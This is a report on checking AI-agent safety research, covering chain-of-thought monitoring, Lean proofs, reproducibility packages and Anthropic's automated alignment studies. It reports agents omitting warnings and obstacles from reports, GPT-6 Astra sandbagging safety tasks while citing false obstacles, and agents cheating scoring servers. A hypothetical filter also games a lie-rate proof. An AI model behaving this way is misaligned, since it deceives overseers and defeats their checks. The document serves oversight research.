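Omissions are harder to catch than false claims, because an auditor who checks a report claim by claim has nothing to check where something was left out. In one test for *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), three AI auditors compared an agent's claims with the records of its work. The agent had used the same data to choose its model and to measure the model's final performance, which tends to inflate the result. It had dropped a warning about this from its report, and all three auditors missed the omission.

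Newer models do not necessarily report their work more fully. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In OpenAI's own safety evaluations, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

The studies differ too much in their tasks and standards to give an error rate for safety research, but they show that a reader should not rely on the text alone. The agent can be required to link each claim to the file or log entry that supports it, so that a reader can check a random sample of the links. It can also be required to list failed attempts, known obstacles and warnings that came up during the work. The agent might also leave things off this list, so an auditor should make a separate list from the logs before reading the agent's.

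People can check a written argument or summary against the logs only if the logs exist. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 papers came with inadequate files or records, even though the task instructions required this documentation. Some lacked plans that the agent should have written before running its tests.

### Explanations and records

An explanation gives reasons to believe a result, while a record shows how the agent reached it. The two can differ even in honest work. A mathematician leaves her failed attempts out of a published proof, and this misleads nobody, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how she found it.

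To check an experimental result, a reader needs a record of every version of the experiment that was run. Suppose the agent tried 40 versions of the honesty test and reported only the one with the lowest lie rate, 3%. Its explanation of that version could be correct at every step, but the 3% would still be misleading.

Software can record which commands an agent ran, which files it changed and what results it got, without relying on the agent's own account. The agent's reasons are harder to record. The best available evidence of them has been the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. People can read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes this method as promising but imperfect and recommends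 further work on it.

OpenAI trains its models on the results of their reasoning and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so the training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought. This was a reason to trust the chain of thought more than an explanation the model writes afterwards for a reader.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper but by September 2026 was warning that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so they can no longer keep the reasoning entirely separate from what they train. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and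 manipulating it, and they have become much more capable without writing out any reasoning. Pachocki thinks developers may be able to overcome these problems, for example by combining the written reasoning with monitors that read a model's internal activity.

OpenAI has since described a failure that bears directly on delegated safety research, and thezvi discusses it in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On safety tasks, GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions, or reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse.

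The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden requirements when they presented a task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research on making AI more capable. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, saw no evidence that the difference was strategic. The model may have found the safety tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly. Either way, the agent's explanation for its slow progress was false. Comparing the matched tasks exposed this, but reading the agent's chain of thought usually would not have.

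A requirement should ask for both an explanation of the result and a separate record of the work. Readers can use the explanation to judge whether the evidence supports the result, although explanations can also raise readers' trust without improving their judgement. To judge how the agent obtained the evidence, readers need logs that the agent cannot edit. The agent's chain of thought can reveal misconduct, but one that shows no misconduct is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

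### How well readers judge written proposals

Even if an argument is clear and matches the records, people still have to decide whether it is any good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree about proposals for safety experiments, and how well AI models predict which proposals those researchers prefer.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all levels of confidence. Agreement was higher, at 68%, for judgements that a researcher made with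 strong confidence after a discussion.

Baig and colleagues built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and none of the other models clearly beat chance. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

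Models do much better when an experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same result. The two benchmarks test different skills, so the comparison is rough. Still, a laboratory should not assume that an agent that excels at improving a measured result can also judge which safety research is worth doing.

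The 77% figure measures agreement between researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to find out who was right. Baig and colleagues selected the pairs for clear preferences, so agreement on a typical pair would be lower. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More time might help with some of the disagreements, but perhaps not most.

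Recordings of the discussions give some idea of which disagreements better writing could prevent. In 17% of cases a researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both researchers found the text confusing, and in 9% one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. Clearer writing with explicit assumptions and references could prevent many of these disagreements. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Better writing cannot resolve these disagreements, but it can make them easier to identify.

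One reader's approval is weak evidence that work is sound when no test can settle the question. An organisation can ask several people to score an argument independently and state their confidence before they discuss it. If they still disagree afterwards, the organisation should report the disagreement to the decision-maker, because an average score would hide it.

### When the stated argument is not the real reason

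One objection to requiring explicit reasons at all is that researchers who disagree about how well a technique will work may not be able to say where their expectations come from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is an analogy. It chose its moves by searching through possible continuations and using a neural network to estimate how promising each position was. It could have listed the continuations for a human player, but the network's estimates depended on what it had learned from a vast number of games, which nobody could have written out as an argument.

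Someone who insisted on an argument could have received a few continuations that happened to agree with the network. These might have convinced him without teaching him much about why the move was good.

Human experts have similar intuitions, and they may invent explicit reasons when others demand them. Suppose an experienced researcher senses that a project will fail. When a colleague presses her for reasons, she mentions two weak studies, which the colleague refutes. If she does not change her mind, the studies were never her real reason, so the debate did not address it. If she does, she may have given up a good judgement because she argued for it badly. Experts could also make worse choices if they are only allowed to choose what they can defend explicitly.

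This objection was first made about people, but it may apply even more to AI agents, because developers can train agents to write arguments that reviewers like. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, even when it has no incentive to deceive, and that research agents may defend explanations that their own data contradict.

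One reply is that an argument can justify a conclusion that the agent reached in some other way. Mathematicians often guess that a theorem is true long before they can prove it, and this doesn't make the proof less valid. If an agent's report shows that a monitoring system caught 990 of 1,000 planted attacks, and readers can check the attacks and the results, they don't need to know what first made the agent think the system would work. The agent should have to give an argument that readers can assess without trusting the agent, but it need not disclose its true motives.

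This reply works less well for hard-to-supervise tasks, where deciding how much weight to give each piece of evidence is itself a judgement. For these tasks, it is better for the agent to present an intuition openly as an intuition and to report the experience behind it and how often similar ones have been right, so that readers can check the agent's record even if they cannot check the intuition. For example, an agent might report that it doubts the honesty result will hold for long tasks, that it cannot fully explain why, and that 45 of its last 60 forecasts of this kind were correct.

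They can also test whether a stated reason affected the agent's conclusion. A team could give a fresh copy of the agent the same materials with the most important piece of evidence reversed. If the copy reaches the same conclusion, the conclusion probably didn't depend on that evidence.

A track record can only cover questions that someone has answered. Researchers may be able to check an agent's forecasts of experimental results within days, but nobody can safely test a very capable model's worst behaviour. A good record on experiments is therefore only indirect evidence that the agent judges such behaviour well.

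## Requiring machine-checked proofs

Someone reading a 200-step safety case will probably check only some of the steps. If the agent writes its argument as a machine-checked proof, a program checks every step, and fluent writing makes no difference to the result. But the agent then has to state its claim precisely enough for a program to process, and people have to check that it is the right claim.

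### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) tried it on the small claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n.

First, a person or a model writes the claim in Lean. A claim about divisibility takes about a line, because Lean's libraries already define numbers and divisibility. A claim about something the libraries don't cover, such as a lie rate, also needs new definitions.

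The model then gives a proof. The claim is true for n = 0, because 6 divides 0. Going from n to the next number increases n³ − n by 3n(n + 1), and 6 always divides that, because either n or n + 1 is even. So if the claim is true for one number, it is true for the next, and since it is true for 0, it is true for all of them.

Last, a small program called the *kernel* checks each step of the proof. It rejects the proof unless every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps.

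A model may need many attempts to find a proof, but Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that nonsense attempts don't matter, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to know how the model found the proof, or even whether it was trying to be honest. No other legibility requirement protects as well against an agent trying to mislead its readers.

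The protection depends on the kernel working correctly. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a bug in summer 2026 briefly let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. A legibility requirement can therefore specify that at least two versions must accept the proof.

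### What people still have to read

If the kernel works, people can skip the proof, but they still have to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions it rests on. Most Lean proofs assume only three standard axioms, but an agent can add others, including the statement it was supposed to prove. It can also mark a step as unfinished, and Lean will still compile the file with a warning. Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem and shows whether any steps are unfinished, so the assumptions are quick to check.

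Checking the parts of a machine-checked proof that people still have to trust can take a long time. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that describe what the software should do and how the processor executes instructions. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, but nobody has to read the proof itself, which is an enormous saving. Still, 26,000 lines would fill more than 500 pages, and a mistake in one of them could make the guarantee worthless.

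When Claude produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, Lean's main mathematical library already contained a statement of the theorem. According to Mereja, a separate program confirmed that Claude had proved that statement and not an easier one. Safety researchers will rarely have an existing statement to check against, because no library contains an agreed definition of honesty, for example.

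### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Suppose a company asks an agent for a filter that edits a model's answers before users see them, and for a proof that no model using the filter has a lie rate above 3%. The agent defines the rate in the obvious way:

lie rate = number of lies ÷ number of graded conversations

The AI then writes a filter that makes every answer too vague for the grading program to classify. The program grades no conversations and finds no lies, so the lie rate is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Lean defines division by zero as zero so that mathematicians don't have to keep proving that their divisors are nonzero. The lie rate is therefore 0, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof that it is below 3%.

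The kernel checked the proof correctly and the theorem is true, but the lie rate it bounds does not measure honesty when the program grades nothing. Someone who read only the statement, "no filtered model has a lie rate above 3%", would be satisfied. To find the problem, she would have to read the definition of the lie rate and ask what happens when there are no grades.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a similar example, in which Lean treats the smallest member of an empty set as zero. They also discuss Meta's 2026 announcement that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Lean accepted the code, and other AIs did most of the checking that it kept the meaning of the originals. One person who examined one of the translated books could not find a target statement without a fatal error.

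### Checking that the statement matches the claim

Eigner and colleagues distinguish between the *claim* an author wants to establish, the *artefact* the tool runs, and the *verdict* the tool reports. Lean links the artefact to the verdict very reliably, but it does not link the claim to the artefact. They propose a *fidelity audit* to examine whether the artefact matches the claim.

Before any tool runs, someone records the claim in the author's own words and every reasonable reading of it. The auditor, which may be an AI, receives only this record, the source text and the finished artefacts, so that it is not influenced by the reasoning of whoever built the proof. The auditor translates each formal statement literally back into ordinary language and looks for hidden default values and unfinished steps. It also changes one number or assumption at a time to see whether the proof still works.

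Either of the last two checks would expose the filter. A literal translation of the definition would read "the number of lies divided by the number of graded conversations, or zero if there were none". If the auditor changed the 3% in the theorem to 0%, the proof would still pass, giving the implausible result that the filter brings every possible model's lie rate down to exactly zero.

The auditor gives each claim one of five verdicts:

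- the artefact is faithful to the claim
- the claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's
- the artefact establishes a different statement
- nobody can determine whether it is faithful, for example because the claim is ambiguous
- a faithful attempt at a proof has failed.

A person then decides what to do about each mismatch and which reading the author meant, since no tool can determine the author's intent. Eigner and colleagues show why this can matter with the claim that the maximum of x·e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so Lean proved the claim with 0.37 as a rounded figure and refuted it with 0.37 as an exact one.

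The audit is sensible, but there is little evidence yet about how well it works. Eigner and colleagues ran their proof tools on two short claims but did not run the audit on either. They have not measured how many mismatches it finds or how much time it takes. In their set-up, the same AI writes the formal statements and translates them back, so it could misread the claim the same way twice. They suggest repeating a sample of audits with a different model or a human reviewer.

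Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a faithful translation exists. Their proof uses texts built to be hard, so it does not prevent a person from checking a particular one-page statement, but it does rule out an automatic fidelity checker that is always right.

### Where proofs already work

The case for requiring proofs is strongest for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company worked with Theorem, a formal verification firm, to have Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

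These libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can never cover every input. Claude converted them into formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do, and then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. The technology news site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

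Nobody will ever understand those 180 million lines, but that hardly matters here, because it is enough that they can be checked. People had written down what they wanted to test before Claude began, so its specifications could be compared with what they wrote. "This program never crashes" is also easy to understand, and it means much the same to the programmer, the proof checker and the user.

However, the guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time on one family of processors, and a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Metz argues more broadly in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to specify how software should behave before an AI can verify it, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

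### What safety research can state formally

Some claims in safety research are about software, so agents can already prove them. Others are about mathematics or how a model behaves in the world. The hypothetical report on the model that lied in 3% of conversations would contain several kinds of claim.

| Claim | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The grading program reports every conversation it skips | That this is so for all inputs up to a given size | Whether its grading rules are any good |
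| Nobody has changed the conversation logs | That any change would be detectable, given standard assumptions about cryptography | Whether the logs were complete to begin with |
| An answer that contradicts an earlier one is a lie | Nothing, because this is a definition | Whether it covers the dishonesty that matters |
| The model will be honest on long tasks | Nothing yet, because nobody can state it formally | Everything |

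Trying to prove that the agent's program reported every skipped conversation would have been valuable, because the program silently skipped 200 of them and the attempt would have failed.

Outside evaluators also need to know that a company is serving its customers the same model they tested. FlashProve, which Anthropic's researchers and academic collaborators released in November 2026, can produce a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The team used Lean to prove that the method is sound. However, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not promise that the research paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the other two. FlashProve is still a prototype, and used about 72 times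 as much computing time per reply as running the same model normally.

Theorems about idealised AI systems are harder to apply. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, for a broad class of problems, a judge with limited computing power can settle disputes between two debaters even if it could not solve the problem itself. Lean could check a theorem like this, but not whether two real models behave like the debaters in it, which is an empirical question.

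The most important claims in an overall safety assessment mostly cannot be proved. No one has a formal definition of deception that covers everything people worry about, or a description of the world exact enough to prove what a model will do in it. Eigner and colleagues likewise say that their tools cannot check claims that need testing against data. An agent can still produce something that looks like a proof of such a claim by assuming the hard part. For example, it could assume that a model behaves the same way in use as in tests, and prove from this that the model is safe. The proof would be valid, but all of the risk would be in the assumption. Requiring a proof for every safety claim would reward agents for doing this.

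### Whether checked proofs bring understanding

If a machine-checked proof of an important result naturally led to understanding, a legibility requirement would need little else. Mathematicians have long argued about whether such proofs do, and they have had much experience with the question in 2026.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, so mathematicians were accepting the theorem partly on the evidence of an experiment. The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is only how people check it and does not affect whether it is one.

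Later work helps to separate the two complaints. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts that in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four colour theorem's proof, about 60,000 lines long, that a proof checker could verify in full. This removed almost any reason to doubt the theorem, but the proof still works through hundreds of cases, so it gives no short explanation of why four colours are enough.

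In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof reflected a desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He thought the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and that proofs were valuable as far as they did this.

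Early in his career, William Thurston proved major theorems about foliations, a type of geometric structure, but few others could follow his write-ups. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the field, partly because they expected him to solve its remaining problems. In his later work he put much more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and others built on it. A safety team could lose its researchers in the same way if agents delivered results faster than anyone could learn from them.

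Mathematicians can accept a machine-checked proof that they do not yet understand, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof takes about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times reports that by the next day the organisation that develops Lean had checked it and expressed "full confidence" in it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich also accepts the proof, but told the Associated Press, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet". The Associated Press article, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), also reports that Alpöge published the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

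The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns low-degree polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1. It implies that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage on most random inputs for a large class of yes-or-no problems. Early in November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that its research system had found using an Anthropic model, along with a Lean version. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone over and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition of it.

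Lean did not give them that understanding, but it probably made working toward it more worthwhile. In 2019 Aaronson wrote about an earlier attempt at the conjecture, whose proof turned out to be wrong. An expert who spends weeks studying a checked proof is much less likely to find at the end that there was nothing to learn.

There are not enough experts to study every result this closely. Eigner and colleagues report that OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October alone, about 42% of them with a Lean version of the main result. A month earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Bastounis and colleagues quote this statement and add that mathematicians are unlikely to read millions of lines of Lean to understand a result.

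Safety researchers have different aims from mathematicians and may sometimes need only the answer, as with the software libraries. But a researcher who wants to adapt a theorem about one training method to another needs to know why it holds, and she probably can't learn that from the checked proof alone.

### What to require besides the proof

Every checked proof should come with a plain-language version of its statement, a list of its assumptions and an explanation of each new definition. Someone who did not write the proof should compare these with the original claim and try the definitions on extreme cases, such as a model that always lies or a test that grades nothing.

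For important claims, two teams can write the formal statement separately, working only from the plain-language version. The agent then tries to prove that the two statements are equivalent. In the filter example, a second team might have required the program to grade at least 95% of conversations, and the equivalence proof would have failed. The library's existing statement provided the same protection for Fermat's Last Theorem. The protection is weaker if both teams use the same model to write their statements, because both could make the same misreading.

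When people will have to extend a result, or judge whether it still applies to a new system, the requirement should also include an exposition written by a person, with a separate check that it matches the formal proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw that Lean had accepted the proof, and then studied the original written argument, would have learned the wrong argument.

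A large formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. OpenAI published its proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, both as a paper and in Lean. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. Elsewhere the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper contains an error, but the Lean check does not show that the paper's argument works. The written proof should therefore identify the formal result that corresponds to each main step and any differences between the two.

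A second proof can help if the first is too long or strange for anyone to explain. It may be shorter, or show that one of the assumptions was unnecessary. It adds little confidence that the statement is true, since the kernel has already checked the first proof, and it cannot correct a formal statement that doesn't express the intended claim. An organisation could ask the agent to look for a proof that an expert can present in an hour, and accept the first proof for narrow uses in the meantime.

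## Requiring experiments that other people can rerun

Nobody can yet prove that a model will be honest on long tasks, so evidence that it will be has to come from experiments. A legibility requirement can make the agent hand over everything another team would need to repeat an experiment. It should also specify how that team uses the material, because rerunning the same code is a much weaker check than testing the claim in a new way.

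### What the agent has to hand over

AI research agents do nearly all their work on computers, so they can record it more completely than most human researchers do. For the invented honesty test, a complete package would contain:

- the code, including the grading program and every file it depends on
- the data, meaning the 1,000 situations, the model's raw answers and their grades
- the random seeds, which are numbers that let someone repeat the computer's random choices
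- the environment, meaning the exact versions and settings of the models and software
- every run, including those that failed or that the agent abandoned
- the analysis plan, written before the agent saw any results
- a log of decisions, showing what the agent changed, when and why.

For *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five AI research systems and reran the programs behind them. One system had left out helper files that five of its 15 programs needed. A program from another system scored 26.26 originally but 22.34 in the rerun, because a setting that switched on extra tuning had a different value. Another of that system's papers reported a score of 25.39, taken from a different experiment, for a program that scored 22.79.

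Mix-ups of this last kind are common. *Beyond fabrication* examined 256 numerical claims in 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. Searching the files for each number accepted at least 87% of these misattributed numbers, so the links between claims and files have to identify the exact run. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a checklist on which authors identify the code behind each figure or table and state how closely a rerun should agree with it.

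Stating in advance how closely a rerun should match the original result prevents arguments later. If another team repeated the honesty test and graded 800 new conversations, chance alone could easily move the lie rate from 3% to between about 1.3% and 4.7%. A result of 4% would therefore agree with the original, but 9% would not.

The analysis plan protects against hindsight only if the agent cannot revise it. In their study of alignment failures, Chen and colleagues required agents to write a "mini-paper" on each method before training began, describing the method and the reasons for trying it. The system then froze the text and published it with the result. An AI monitor compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the text omitted a detail needed to repeat the run.

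Even a complete package will not let anyone repeat the agent's discovery process exactly. *Infinity Machine* (2026) comes with the task text, the agents' notebooks and search code, a program that verifies each solution, and digital fingerprints that reveal changes to the files. Anyone can recheck the solutions, but rerunning the agents will produce different proposals. A safety team should therefore save the original transcripts and the tested model's raw answers. If the company later withdraws the model, other people can at least regrade those answers.

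*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that the code was available for 83% of them, but the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. Some safety material, such as test questions, should not be published because developers could accidentally train later models on it. An independent laboratory can instead hold everything needed to rerun the experiment.

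### Four checks of increasing strength

A team that receives the package can change nothing, or it can change the data, the code or the whole test.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Invented or misattributed numbers, missing files, hidden settings | Bugs, because they run again too |
| Repeat with new data | Lucky results, and methods that fit only the original questions | Bugs, and a measure that is wrong in the same way every time |
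| Reimplement from the description | Bugs, and details that matter but are missing from the description | Flaws in the measure that the description specifies |
| Test the claim in a new setting | Results that depend on one model, task or measure | Flaws common to both settings |

A rerun of the honesty test would skip the same 200 unclassifiable conversations and reproduce the 3%, and a repeat with 1,000 new situations would probably skip about as many. A team writing its own grading program from the description would have to decide how to handle unclassifiable answers, and would notice that the description does not cover them. But the team would still count evasive answers as honest, because the description defines a lie as a contradiction. Finding out whether the model misleads people in other ways, or on tasks that last for hours, requires a different test.

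The stronger checks are harder to interpret when they fail. If a rerun gives a different number, something is wrong with the package or the report. If a reimplementation fails, the second team may have made a mistake. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that Faraday, an agent built to replicate papers, sometimes failed on work that its developers were confident was sound. The developers do not treat any of its failures as evidence against the original research. And if an agent's claim fails in a new setting, it may still be true in the old one, but with a narrower scope than the agent gave it.

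Reimplementation is more informative when a person or a differently trained model does it, because a second copy of the same agent may fill a gap in the description with the same wrong guess.

### How often AI-produced research passes

Meng and colleagues audited five systems and found that rerunning the code reproduced the reported score in 42 of 60 papers. The rates ranged from five of 12 for two of the systems to 12 of 12 for ScientistOne, which they had designed to record the evidence for each claim. The written description of the method matched the code in only 39 of 75 papers. One system passed the rerun in 11 of 12 papers but described its method accurately in only five of 15, so anyone reimplementing its work from the text would often have built something else. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI for Auto-Research* that generated code can run while implementing the wrong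 algorithm.

Agents differ widely in how often the results they report match their own code and logs. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers, then checked each paper against its code and logs. Reported results did not match in 5% of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% by Anthropic's Claude Code and 77% by Moonshot's Kimi Code. An automated reviewer that saw only the text had scored Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference.

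Those agents used models from early 2026, and pass rates also depend on the judge. *Beyond fabrication* had a second AI judge regrade 30 papers from an existing benchmark, and the second judge passed twice as many as the official one. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report a more encouraging result in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They let groups of agents work for weeks on optimisation theory and physical science, and found no major scientific error in the part of the work they had checked. They estimate that reviewing the rest would take them months.

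Human research is also hard to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (2026) cites an effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code. A laboratory should not expect a 100% success rate from agents, but it can expect a far more complete package.

Agents can do some of the checking. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code, given the original code and data, fully reproduced every paper that used Python and over 70% of those that used R or Stata. The task is much harder without the code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), just over 40% of the social science estimates that the strongest agents produced exactly matched the originals. RECLAIM's strongest agent reproduced 41% of machine learning papers when it had the code, data and trained model, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 12% when it had no code. So a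 laboratory could have agents rerun almost everything, and have people do the most important reimplementations and work out why others failed.

### Anthropic's April study

Two studies from Anthropic show what happens when agents do alignment research that has a measurable goal. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI more capable than they are. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

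performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible student's score − teacher's score)

The "best possible" student is the same strong model trained on the correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the best possible student gets 80%, and a student trained with a new method gets 75%, that method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

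The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' performance. They could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server, so they were partly choosing methods by their test results. Trying the methods on other tasks is a better test, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding model worse.

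The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap. Neither account describes a production trial of the method that reached 0.97.

The agents found several ways to cheat. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some tried many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace, but agents recovered some of them by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

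The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data even passed a test on separate, harder questions, because those questions had the same patterns. A requirement should therefore include testing on entirely new datasets and inspecting how the winning method works.

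### Anthropic's August study

Chen and colleagues studied ten alignment failures, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, and each method could train a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

To combine the visible benchmarks into one score, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark and took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark therefore scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

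The best methods improved results on the hidden benchmarks and also worked on other models, up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better on almost every failure when tested with Petri, a tool in which an AI plays out difficult situations with the model over several turns. Petri is the cleanest test because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to test further, but had not used Petri to choose anything.

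For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of three points, the best of them would appear about eight points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, but they report that starting agents from the human ideas gave no improvement over letting the agents choose their own.

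Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the study's reported methods came from cheating, although Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap that Petri measured, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. The trial covered only the ten failures, so it does not show that 60 hours of an agent's work could replace the rest of that training.

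### What people learned about why the methods work

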